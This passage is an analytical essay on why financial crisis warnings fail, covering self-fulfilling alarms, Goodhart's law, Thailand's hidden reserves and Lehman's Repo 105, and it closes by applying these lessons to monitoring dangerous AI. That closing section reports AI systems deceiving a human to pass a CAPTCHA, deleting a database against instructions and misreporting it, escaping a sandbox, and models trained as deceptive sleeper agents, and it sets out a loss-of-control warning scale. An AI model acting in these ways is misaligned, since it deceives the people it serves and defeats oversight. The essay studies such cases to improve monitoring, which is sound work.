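A warning can also cause the event it predicts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy, and one of his examples was a bank run. Customers believe a false rumour that their bank is failing and withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank.

The investor George Soros has a broader theory of markets, which he calls reflexivity. As Patomäki describes it, people's views and events help to shape each other, but neither fully determines the other. In a boom, beliefs and events can reinforce each other while drifting further apart, until the gap becomes too wide to last. Soros sees the crash of 2008 as one such case. The theory gives a plausible account of why booms go too far, but it is hard to turn into an indicator because it sets no threshold for the gap.

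Models of currency attacks are more precise about when a warning could do harm. In a standard example, a central bank defends a peg with $10 billion in reserves. Two investors each hold $6 billion worth of the local currency and would pay a small fee to sell it. If only one sells, the central bank can pay, the peg survives and the seller loses the fee. If both sell, they demand $12 billion, the peg breaks and both profit from the devaluation. So each investor should sell if he expects the other to sell, and otherwise do nothing.

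With $20 billion in reserves, the central bank could pay both investors, so a warning would be harmless. With $5 billion, either investor could break the peg alone, so a crisis is likely with or without a warning. In the middle case, where breaking the peg takes both investors, a public warning could start the attack because each knows that the other has read it too. Morris and Shin's argument that an attack has a single trigger point relied on speculators having slightly different information about the economy. A sufficiently precise public warning gives them all the same information, which may make it uncertain again whether they will attack.

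Warnings that cause crises make a model look more accurate. In a scheme by Richard Henshel that Patomäki reproduces, a self-fulfilling effect makes a forecast more accurate if it only claims that something will pass a certain mark. The effect on the accuracy of an exact forecast is uncertain because the reaction may overshoot. An investor panic could turn a predicted 10 percent fall in a currency into a 30 percent fall. Most alarms in early warning systems only predict that a mark will be passed, so a panic would improve their record.

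The crises that warnings prevent and the ones they cause may even cancel out. In the earlier example, government action reduced 40 crises to 25 and left 75 calm episodes. If published warnings then started a run in a fifth of those 75, they would cause 15 new crises and bring the total back to 40. The model would seem exactly as accurate as before, although the warnings had prevented 15 crises and caused 15 others.

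### Should warnings be public?

When the European Union was setting up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the whole financial system, officials cautioned that public warnings might frighten markets and become self-fulfilling. They proposed deciding case by case whether to publish a warning. This leaves room for judgment, but it could also make each published warning more alarming, because investors would know that the board had considered the danger serious enough to risk a panic.

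Bussière also sees problems with secrecy, because the results could leak or another economist could replicate the model and publish them. He thinks it may be better to publish often, so that investors and governments react to each small deterioration instead of to one sudden alarm. Lucas favors openness because people's responses to a policy become predictable only when they understand it. He says policymakers who want to forecast those responses must take citizens "into their confidence".

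The case for frequent publication is strongest when a country's condition worsens gradually. In the example with two investors, a country whose reserves were slowly falling from $20 billion would get its first warnings while it could still defend the peg. But if officials began publishing only after reserves had fallen to $10 billion, the first report might start the attack. Starting in calm times would therefore be safer, though governments are least interested in warnings then.

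Grabel (2003), in *Predicting Financial Crisis in Developing Economies*, doubts that better information would make markets safer. She describes a "predictor credibility paradox", in which trust in an indicator can undermine its ability to predict. Investors who trust it may sell in panic when it gives an alarm, and may take greater risks when it does not, because they expect to be warned in time.

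Part of her objection is that danger is a matter of interpretation. Investors may read a growing current account deficit as a sign that a country is living beyond its means or that foreigners are eager to invest there. High American share prices relative to earnings seemed to confirm a "new economy" during the boom and looked like a serious problem soon afterwards. Investors' reactions to an alarm may change with the mood of the market even if the threshold that triggers it is fixed.

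Grabel is right that an alarm alone does not make anyone act in a stabilizing way. But she presents the early warning project as an attempt to inform investors and let free markets do the rest. That fairly describes much of what the G7 leaders hoped for in 1995, but the IMF mostly used its models internally, to decide which countries needed attention. She also names no crisis that a model's published warning had started. Private banks seem to have given little weight even to their own models, which makes a panic less likely, though that could change if the models improved.

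Her alternative is to connect each indicator, which she calls a "trip wire", to an automatic restriction, or "speed bump". For example, if foreigners had invested so much in a country's shares and bonds that a sudden exit would be dangerous, new foreign money would have to wait until the domestic market had grown. She prefers limits on money coming in because limits on money going out are more likely to cause panic. The restrictions would begin early and tighten gradually. If one country activated its restrictions, similar countries could do the same, in case investors became nervous about those countries too.

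Unlike information alone, a speed bump gives the warning a definite consequence. But the Lucas critique also applies to Grabel's proposal. Investors who know that a restriction is coming have a reason to bring their money in sooner, just as companies hurry to use a temporary tax credit. This could push the country past the trip wire faster than if no restriction were expected. A gradual restriction would reduce the incentive to rush, since investors would lose less by arriving late.

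### When regulators watch market prices

Share and bond prices react faster than official statistics, so many economists have urged bank regulators to use them as warnings. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) shows why this can be self-defeating. Prices partly reflect what investors expect the regulator to do, so prices may reveal less once the regulator relies on them.

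An invented example shows how this happens. Without any intervention, a share in a bank is worth $40 if the bank is weak, $60 if it is average and $100 if it is strong. The regulator cannot tell which kind of bank it is, but investors can. Intervention would add $20 to each share's value, and the regulator wants to intervene only if the bank is weak.

If the regulator never intervenes, a share price of $40 reveals a weak bank. But if investors expect the regulator to rescue weak banks, they will pay $60 for a share in one, the same as for an average bank that gets no help. The regulator then cannot tell from a $60 price whether to act. If it never acts at that price, shares in weak banks fall back to $40 and reveal the problem again, which gives the regulator a reason to act.

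The regulator can resolve this circularity if it has enough information of its own. A price of $60 still rules out a strong bank, and even a rough inspection might distinguish a weak bank from an average one. An earlier version of the paper on bank supervision, also called *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, concludes that regulators can use market prices only if investors do not know too much more than the regulators do. So prices can be a useful addition to inspections, but they are a poor substitute for them. An intervention may also affect the bank's shares and bonds differently, so comparing their prices could help to identify a weak bank.

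Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford had made a similar argument about inflation in 1997. Suppose a central bank adjusts interest rates until private forecasts of inflation equal its target. If forecasters understand this and expect it to succeed, they will always predict the target. Their forecasts then no longer contain the information about the economy that the central bank needs to choose the right interest rate.

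Intervention can also make it less profitable to find out which banks are weak. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) studies this effect. Suppose a bank's shares trade at $60 and a speculator discovers that they are worth $40. By betting against the bank, she can expect to earn $20 per share. But if her trades push the price down and prompt a rescue that raises the value to $55, she earns only $5. If her research cost $8 per share, she loses money. Fewer people will then look for weak banks, so prices will contain less information about them.

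These results are theoretical, so they show that prices can lose information but not how much they lose in practice. They fit one explanation of the calm before the Asian crisis, that lenders expected a rescue and so charged risky borrowers too little. They apply less directly to indicators like the credit-to-GDP gap, because total credit in an economy usually changes slowly, whereas a share price can change within minutes of a rumour about a rescue.

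### An AI model for regulators

Dave Gilson's *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis* (2026), published by Stanford's business school, describes a model that might help regulators spot trouble. In the study behind the article, *Financial Regulation and AI*, Clayton and Coppola (2025) ask whether a regulator should use a model that predicts well but does not explain what the regulator's intervention would do. Coppola calls this choice between accurate predictions and an understanding of causes a "Faustian bargain".

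Their model is a neural network that learns from quarterly data on which investors hold which assets. It represents the data as a network that links each investor to the assets they own. In one task, the researchers hid some of the holdings and had the model fill them in. Its answers had a correlation of more than 0.90 with the true values. In the harder task, it predicted which investors would buy or sell more of an asset than others did over the next quarter, and the correlation was just under 0.30.

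The researchers trained the model on no data after the third quarter of 2019, so the market crash of 2020 was a strict out-of-sample test. They report that it predicted trades about as well in the crash as in calmer times. This is impressive given how unusual the episode was, but a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in trades. The model predicted who would sell what but did not predict the crash itself, so Gilson's title overstates what the study shows. Once a crisis had begun, a regulator could use such forecasts to see where forced sales might do the most damage.

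A later version, *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* (2026), covers investment funds and other non-bank institutions with nearly $40 trillion in assets. In periods of stress, its model explained more than ten times as much of the variation in returns across assets as traditional approaches did. That is a large improvement, but the model may still be of limited use if the traditional approaches explained very little.

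Clayton and Coppola also built a theoretical model of how investors would respond. In the model, investors first choose their assets, and some later have to sell in a hurry, which lowers prices and hurts other sellers. The regulator can tax these sales to slow them down. How strongly it should intervene in a market depends on how much the tax would change the price, multiplied by how much good a higher price would do. The AI model helps estimate the second factor by predicting how much investors will sell. If the regulator has no idea whether the tax will raise or lower prices in a market, even a perfect forecast of sales there gives it no reason to act.

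Predictions are most valuable in markets where the regulator already understands the effects of its own actions. This partly answers the Lucas critique, because the regulator does not have to assume that investors will keep behaving as they did in the past, though it needs to know something about how they will respond.

Investors in the theoretical model know that the regulator may intervene. The prospect of a tax on sales makes risky assets less attractive to them. But successful intervention keeps prices higher in a crisis, which makes the same assets safer to hold and encourages investors to buy more. This encouragement can be especially strong when the regulator cannot reach every investor who holds the asset. In Gilson's article, Coppola adds that investors may move their risks where the regulator cannot see them.

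If the regulator pays investors to keep their assets instead of taxing sales, the chance of receiving the subsidy gives investors a further reason to buy risky assets. More accurate predictions do not worsen this problem as long as they only improve the targeting and leave the average subsidy unchanged. This result assumes that the predictions contain no information about how well the intervention works. If they did, the regulator might change the average size of its interventions, and investors would adjust.

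*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) raises the possibility that AI could learn how private firms react to each policy and so overcome the Lucas critique. This might work for routine rules that regulators change often. It is much less promising for crises, because past data cannot contain reactions to an untried policy, and there are few examples even of the policies governments have tried.

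The 2020 test does not settle the matter either. No regulator was acting on the model's forecasts at the time, so investors had no reason to change their trades in response. Coppola himself says the approach needs much more research before central banks use it. In a limited trial, a regulator could act on the forecasts in some randomly chosen markets and only record them in others, then check whether the forecasts became less accurate where investors expected it to act.

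## Can banks and governments make the indicators look safe?

Banks and governments can make some indicators look safe, at least for a while. In 1997, Thailand's central bank hid claims on its reserves. In 2007 and 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers moved debt off its books at the end of each quarter. In both cases, other figures already showed serious weaknesses, so deception only partly explains why warnings failed.

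### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a pattern seen in past data is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was talking about the British money supply, which for some years had moved fairly consistently with incomes and interest rates. The authorities therefore thought they could use interest rates to control it, and in 1971 they removed direct controls on bank lending. Banks then competed for business by lending far more, and the relationship broke down.

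In a later account, *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line". He would have expected the relations to deteriorate somewhat anyway, given the oil shock and the property boom and bust of the time. But he was struck that they seemed to break down most for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. Patomäki doubts that the attempt at control caused the breakdown in Britain, because deregulation gave banks reason to lend more whatever the authorities were targeting.

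Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law is about real regularities rather than flukes, but that these can depend on the institutions of their time. Like the Lucas critique, the law is a reason not to trust old relationships under new policies, but it gives no way to predict what will go wrong.

A reassuring crisis indicator can mislead in three ways. Someone may falsify the figure or temporarily improve it for the reporting date. The risk may move somewhere the indicator doesn't cover. Or the indicator may be accurate but encourage people to take more risk.

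### Thailand's missing reserves

When a central bank spends dollars to defend a peg, its published reserves fall. In the spring of 1997, the Bank of Thailand increasingly used forward swaps instead, which committed it to deliver dollars later. Its reported reserves stayed largely intact, although it had already promised much of the money.

According to the IMF's official history of the period, the central bank neither published the commitments nor told the IMF about them. In April, IMF officials concluded that the crisis had passed and stopped pressing Thailand to devalue. In early May, the bank sold more than $6 billion forward in a single day, which brought its reserves net of commitments close to zero. In the early warning model that Edison rebuilt, a 9.2 percent fall in reserves over a year was enough to trigger a signal for Thailand. That one day's sales were more than twice that share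 of the bank's reserves of about $30 billion.

By then IMF staff were suspicious, because the bank was obviously intervening heavily but its gross reserves hardly seemed to fall. Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, asked for the size of the commitments but did not get it. The Thai authorities revealed the figure to the IMF only when they negotiated a rescue loan after the baht's collapse in July. They published it on 21 August, mainly because the United States insisted. The commitments came to $23.4 billion, more than the rescue package of about $17 billion, and the baht kept falling.

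Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports a larger gap, with $30 billion in reported reserves and only $1.14 billion actually left. The two accounts don't quite match, since subtracting $23.4 billion from $30 billion leaves $6.6 billion. The newspaper's figure may be from a different date or exclude other money that the bank could not use.

The secrecy hid how soon the peg would fail, but there was plenty of other evidence that it was in danger. *Anatomy of the Thai Economic Crisis* (Siamwalla, 2000) reports a current account deficit of 8 percent of output in both 1995 and 1996. Between the end of 1988 and the end of 1996, the share of property loans rose from 6.3 to 14.8 percent of banks' lending, and from 9.1 to 24.3 percent of finance companies' lending. The IMF had been urging Thailand to change course since June 1995. The Nukul Commission, the Thai government's official inquiry,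 wrote in 1998 that any ordinary person could have seen in early 1997 that the peg was impossible to protect. The commission had the benefit of hindsight, but it did not accept that events had simply overwhelmed the officials in charge. According to *A Short Account of the Rise and Fall* (Pasuk and Baker), it blamed the technocrats, whom a World Bank book had praised for their prudence a year before the crisis.

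Thai banks' bad loans also looked smaller than they were, because the central bank's definition counted a loan as bad only after 12 months of missed payments. The central bank tightened the definition after July 1997, and the reported share of bad loans eventually rose above 40 percent. Much of that rise was real, however, because the recession and the fall of the baht ruined many borrowers.

### Lehman's quarter-ends

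Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards. This is in effect a loan, so it normally appears in the bank's accounts as a debt. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), written for the court that handled Lehman's bankruptcy, examined the bank's use of a variant called Repo 105. Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, more than in an ordinary repo, and on that basis recorded the deal as a sale.

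Suppose a bank has assets of $160 billion and equity, the owners' money, of $10 billion, so its leverage is 16. Just before the quarter ends, it "sells" $10 billion of bonds in this way and repays other debts with the cash. It now reports $150 billion of assets and leverage of 15. A few days into the new quarter, it borrows the money again to buy back the bonds, and its leverage returns to 16.

The next table shows how Lehman's deals changed its net leverage, which is calculated without certain low-risk and intangible assets. The amounts include similar deals that used shares.

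| End of quarter | Repo 105 deals | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

The deals lowered reported leverage by 10 to 13 percent. Lehman's auditor normally treated a change of 0.1 in the ratio as significant, and these changes were at least 17 times as large. But the deals had little effect on the trend. From November to May, net leverage fell by 4.0 points in the published figures and by 3.9 points without the deals. By this measure, most of the improvement Lehman advertised to investors was real, although the company still had more debt than it reported.

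Lehman had used Repo 105 since about 2001, but it used it more after investors and analysts began pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage in mid-2007. Its internal limit on such deals was $22 billion in the summer of 2006, and by the end of August 2007 it had $36.4 billion outstanding. Lehman could have sold assets instead, but many had become hard to sell without a large loss. Low sale prices would also have cast doubt on the value it claimed for the assets it kept.

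The deals cost more than ordinary repos with the same securities, so Lehman probably wasn't using them just to raise cash. One senior executive called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". No American law firm would approve treating the deals as sales, so Lehman ran them through London, relying on a legal opinion under English law.

Regulators, credit rating agencies and Lehman's own directors told Valukas they had not known about the deals. He left open whether the deals technically complied with the accounting standard, but found enough evidence for a court to conclude that Lehman's reports were materially misleading.

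### Moving the risk elsewhere

Thai banks show how risk can move to where an indicator doesn't cover it. The central bank limited how much a bank could lose directly from a fall in the baht. Banks borrowed dollars abroad and lent dollars to Thai companies, so their debts and loans were in the same currency and they met the limit. But many of the companies earned baht, so they carried the currency risk. When the baht fell, they could not repay, and the banks were left with bad loans.

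International capital rules gave banks in rich countries a similar opportunity on a much larger scale. The rules agreed in Basel in 1988 required a bank to have capital equal to at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A business loan counted in full and most home mortgages at half their value, so $100 million of those mortgages required $4 million of capital. From 2002, American rules counted a mortgage security with one of the top two credit ratings at a fifth of its value.

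Suppose a bank has $5 million of capital and $100 million of mortgages. Mortgages count at half their value in risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 5/50, or 10 percent. The bank turns the mortgages into securities and sells a hedge fund the slice that takes the first $5 million of losses. It keeps the other $95 million, which gets a top rating and so counts at only 20 percent of its value. Its risk-weighted assets are now $19 million, and its capital ratio has risen to 26 percent. Yet the bank still bears every loss beyond the first $5 million, and a nationwide fall in house prices would cause such losses.

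The credit rating was therefore worth money to the bank, which had a reason to arrange the mortgages to make the top-rated slice as large as possible. The issuers of securities paid the rating agencies, which also had little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform in a slump.

Banks could also set up separate companies that used short-term debt to buy loans or securities. Investors lent to these companies partly because the bank promised to step in if other lenders left. Banks had to hold little or no capital against these promises, and the assets did not appear on their balance sheets. When investors stopped renewing the debt in August 2007, banks had to provide the money or take the assets back.

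Capital rules were not the only reason banks securitized loans, since doing so also raised cheap funding and earned fees. But the rules help explain how banks could report sound capital ratios in 2007 and need rescuing a year later. Before these methods became widespread, Rojas-Suarez had already found that the capital ratio was a poor warning of trouble at Latin American banks.

A newer set of rules, Basel II, tied capital more closely to measured risk. Some analysts feared that it would worsen booms and busts, because borrowers seem unlikely to default in good times, so required capital would fall then (IMF, 2008). In July 2007 Northern Rock announced a higher dividend after regulators let it use the new rules, which reduced the capital it needed. Less than two months later, it had to ask the Bank of England for help. But the Basel Committee did not finish the rules until 2006, so they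 came too late to cause most of the boom.

Banks can also hide risk in very rare events. Regulators relied on value-at-risk to measure the risk of banks' trading. This is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one day in 100. A bet might earn $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and lose $300 million on the other day. It would lose about half a million dollars a day on average, but add nothing to value-at-risk, because the $300 million loss happens less than one day in 100.

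### When calm encourages risk

In *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued that such measures can fail even if nobody cheats. He compared the usual risk manager to a weather forecaster, but forecasts of financial risk change the risk because banks trade on them, while weather forecasts don't change the weather. He therefore added a corollary to Goodhart's law, that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes".

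Suppose a bank may hold a position whose value-at-risk is at most $10 million. If daily price changes follow a bell curve,

value-at-risk = 2.33 × daily volatility × size of position

At a volatility of 1 percent, the bank can hold about $430 million. If volatility falls to 0.5 percent, it can hold about $860 million and report the same risk. If volatility then returns to 1 percent, the bank must sell half its position. Other banks with similar models must sell at the same time, which lowers prices and raises volatility, so they have to sell even more.

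Danielsson thinks this happened when Russia defaulted in 1998. Volatility for some assets rose from 16 to 40, and many institutions hit their limits together and all tried to move into safer assets. He sees a similar pattern in the 1987 stock market crash, when investors following the same hedging strategy all tried to sell at once. Regulation played no direct role in 1987, so widespread use of one method can be enough to cause simultaneous selling. He opposes regulators relying on these models, arguing that common rules make banks behave even more alike.

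He also tested the models on data from the 1990s, comparing how often losses exceeded the forecast with how often they should have. A perfect model would have a ratio of 1. For one standard model, the ratio ranged from 0.37 to 2.18 depending on the asset and the amount of past data, so the model sometimes greatly overstated the risk and sometimes greatly understated it. In 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If prices followed a bell curve, even one such move would be practically impossible. VoxEU sensibly concludes that Goldman had grossly underestimated the standard deviation.

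In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), Keating, Shin, Goodhart, Danielsson and colleagues warned that the Basel Committee had not considered how banks would react to its new rules. They feared that the rules would make banks' investment decisions more alike in a crisis and so destabilize the system.

Calm may also do harm years before any sudden sale, by encouraging banks to lend and borrow more. *The Illusion of Control* (Danielsson, 2023) points out that the usual risk measures were very low in 2003, when banks were making decisions that led to the losses of 2008.

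Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested this idea with share prices from 60 countries, covering about 3,700 country-years up to 2010 and going back to 1800 in some cases. For each year, they compared volatility (how much monthly returns varied) with the country's trend, which they estimated only from data up to that year. They then checked whether volatility above or below the trend over the previous five years helped predict a banking crisis.

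The level of volatility did not predict crises once they allowed for other factors such as inflation and public debt. But each percentage point by which volatility had been below its trend was associated with a rise of 1.01 percentage points in the probability of a crisis. That is substantial, because a typical rich country has had a banking crisis only about once every 37 years, or 2.7 percent a year. The effect was smaller when they looked at only the previous year (0.64 points) or at the previous ten years (0.84 points). They suggest that calm takes time to change people's behaviour, but after a decade it no longer seems unusual.

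Low volatility had an AUC of 0.76 as a warning indicator, well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. On the sample Schularick and Taylor used to study credit booms, its AUC was 0.80 alone and 0.85 when combined with credit growth. Their own credit model scored 0.72, but the models differ, so the comparison is inexact.

Some evidence also suggests how calm leads to crises. In 37 countries with credit data since the 1960s, unusually high credit tended to follow long calm periods. Financial institutions' leverage also rose after such periods in 31 countries with data since the 1980s. *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018), a summary of the study, adds that high volatility, like the stress indexes that Cecchetti and Schoenholtz examined, usually comes too late to be a useful warning.

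However, the researchers found no significant link in the data from 1800 to 1913, when far fewer people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. They also found none in 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006, using either of two lists of crises. They plausibly attribute this second result to the small number of crises, but that sample covers the countries and years most like the ones that regulators now worry about. The estimated effect of high volatility was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the effect of low volatility, so the results don't show that high volatility is harmless.

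The correlation also doesn't prove that calm markets cause the lending. Good economic news could both steady share prices and make borrowers more confident. The study controls for several economic conditions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is still credible that calm encourages lending, because a limit based on recent volatility lets a bank take larger positions in calm markets.

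### Which figures were harder to distort

Lehman's deception cannot explain the lack of a clear warning in 2006, because its Repo 105 deals grew most after the American housing market had turned. Those deals lowered its reported net leverage, which still rose from 13.8 in May 2006 to 16.1 in November 2007. American household debt and house prices were also rising fast enough to put the country in Greenwood et al.'s red zone every year from 2002 to 2006. The IMF had much of this information but misread it.

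Household debt was harder to disguise than bank capital. When a bank moves a mortgage off its balance sheet by securitizing it, the household still owes the money, so the loan still counts in the credit-to-GDP gap and a lending boom remains visible. No single bank can change total household debt much, and before 2008 banks had little to gain from making it look smaller, since their capital requirements did not depend on it.

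A current account deficit is harder to hide than a forward contract because most of a country's imports also appear in other countries' export figures. House prices are also relatively hard to manipulate because they come from many separate sales. But such broad measures show little about who will bear the losses. For that, a supervisor needs banks' own figures, which are easier to manipulate.

Some of those figures are harder to manipulate than others. Plain leverage doesn't use risk weights, so a bank can't exploit them, though Lehman still distorted its leverage on reporting dates. An average over the whole quarter would have been much harder to distort. A $50 billion deal that lasts ten days lowers assets by $50 billion on the reporting date, but lowers the average over a 90-day quarter by only about $5.6 billion. To lower the average by $50 billion, the bank would have to keep the deal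 going all quarter and pay the extra cost throughout.

The credit-to-GDP gap may become less reliable now that bank capital rules refer to it. Banks have a reason to argue for a way of calculating the trend that makes the gap smaller, and lending may move to foreign or lightly regulated lenders that national statistics cover poorly. Low stock market volatility might remain a more reliable warning sign, since a bank that wanted to look safe would have to make the whole market more volatile. But governments and central banks can affect volatility, and nobody has yet tested how well it predicts crises when regulators act on it.

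## What does this record imply for monitoring dangerous AI?

Monitoring AI for danger has most of the weaknesses economists found when they tried to predict financial crises, and the shortage of past cases is much worse. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can check whether a warning threshold is set correctly. But researchers can copy an AI model and test it thousands of times, which is impossible with an economy.

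In late 2026, warnings about dangerous AI come from four main sources. Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind extended its safety rules to models that might interfere with attempts to change or shut them down. Developers and outside groups also test models before release. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, testers asked it to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The model hired a worker online to solve the puzzle and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

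After release, developers can monitor what a model does, such as whether it opens network connections that its task does not require. The last source is incident reports, many of which now involve AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks largely on their own. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that since late August 2026 a case of agents acting outside their instructions has come to light every week or two.

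### A warning scale for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, try to combine such evidence on one scale. They adapted a method that US intelligence used in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. They define loss of control as an AI system straying so far from its permitted limits that its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the harm.

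The proposed framework has seven indicators, each a behaviour that could lead towards loss of control. An indication is a documented case of one of these behaviours, and it serves the same purpose as a signal in a financial model.

| Indicator | What an analyst looks for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden goal while seeming to follow instructions |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight |
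| Deception | Creating false beliefs by lying or leaving things out |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or data beyond the task |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release |

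The severity of the situation depends mainly on where the indications appear and how many appear together.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
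| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The scale is hard to apply even to a well-documented case. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that the deletion couldn't be undone. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case fits Level 4 because it involved three indicators, concealment and measurable harm, but it also fits Level 2 because it was isolated and quickly contained.

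In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can still be reversed. By that rule, the incident belongs below Level 4. Two careful analysts could still assign different levels from the same facts, so the scale, unlike the signals approach, is not yet a fixed procedure.

Monitoring is harder still when it has to establish motive. In the framework's interpretation, the assistant hid its mistake so that nobody would intervene. But it may have produced plausible records and a wrong answer about recovery without intending to hide anything, as language models often do when they lack the right answer. A log of its actions would prove the deletion but would not show which explanation is correct. Grabel similarly argued that the meaning of financial indicators depends on who is reading them.

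The paper does not assign a current level. Its evidence implies at least Level 2, since it reports that all seven indicators have appeared in real use as well as in research. The agent incidents of autumn 2026 could support Level 3. But the framework does not yet specify a response for each level, so a minister told that the level had risen to 3 would not know what to do differently.

Levels 4 and 5 mostly describe harm that is already happening, like the sudden losses of reserves that show up in the data once a currency crisis has begun. The authors acknowledge that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond. The lower levels are more useful as warnings, provided that someone has decided beforehand what to do when each one is reached.

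### Who goes unwatched

Before 2008 the IMF left rich countries out of its Vulnerability Exercise. AI monitoring has almost the opposite gap, since the largest American companies get the most attention. The American AI developer Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge covers only the developers that make it, just as the IMF's financial-sector assessments covered only the countries that agreed to them.

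Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer cannot monitor how people use the copies or recall them if a danger emerges later, so tests before release matter more for these models.

The people who use AI may also lack the means to notice a problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of a system for distributing humanitarian aid that learns to maximise delivery speed. It might neglect people who are hard to reach, and in a country with few auditors this could continue for a long time.

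Even at the closely watched companies, outsiders may be unable to use the most capable models. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated computing environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A test scheduled for just before release would have come too late to catch this.

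The escape is also hard to place on the severity scale, because it happened during training, which is neither a controlled test nor ordinary use. An analyst who counted training as research would rate it Level 1, below an isolated mishap with a released chatbot. A scale for AI should probably give more weight to the model's capabilities and what it gained access to, and less to whether the public could use the model.

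For now, watching a few companies closely could still cover much of the danger from new abilities, because those abilities usually appear first in the most advanced models. It would help less with dangers from wide distribution, since even a weaker model can do a lot of harm when many people have it.

### No catastrophe to learn from

Kaminsky could study 76 currency crises. For an AI catastrophe there are no pre-crisis months to count, so nobody can calculate a noise-to-signal ratio. The severity scale also sets no period within which a loss of control should follow a warning, so no warning can ever count as a false alarm.

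The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the chance of one were the same every year, at p. The chance of four quiet years in a row would be

(1 − p)⁴

If the yearly risk were 50 percent, the chance of four quiet years in a row would still be about 6 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, four quiet years therefore rule out only a yearly risk above about 53 percent. Estimates have to come from other evidence, especially since the models of 2026 are very different from those of 2022. The 53 percent figure is only an upper limit and gives no reason to think the risk is close to it.

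Smaller incidents are one substitute, but counting them can mislead. If agents caused 10 incidents in a million tasks last year and 40 in 8 million this year, the count quadrupled while the rate per task halved. The count is relevant to total harm, but judging whether agents are becoming safer requires the rate. The severity scale relies on counts and patterns, so growing use alone could raise the severity rating.

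Some of the framework's evidence also lacks a baseline. As a case of goal misgeneralisation, it cites a study that found security vulnerabilities in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. The framework gives no figure for comparable code written by people, which is needed to judge whether 12 percent is a warning sign.

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of disasters by creating dangerous models on purpose. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively in certain situations. The behaviour survived later safety training, which in some cases made the models better at hiding it. Anyone who builds a monitoring system can test it on such models and see how many it catches. Economists could not test their indicators this way, because they could not start a banking crisis. However, the results may not carry over, because a model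 trained to deceive may be easier or harder to catch than one that picked up deception by accident.

Even with a perfect detector of deception, regulators would have to decide how much deception should trigger an alarm. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors argue that a 5 percent chance of the worst outcome would be enough to make loss of control a national priority. That is a reasonable judgment about how bad the outcome would be, but a regulator could not use it to work out which test score corresponds to a 5 percent chance.

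### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Measuring perplexity does not require a list of dangerous behaviours.

Language models usually go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and successful attempts earn a reward. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. The developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

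log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, and lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. In it, Pachocki expects major new abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He wants developers to commit to limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

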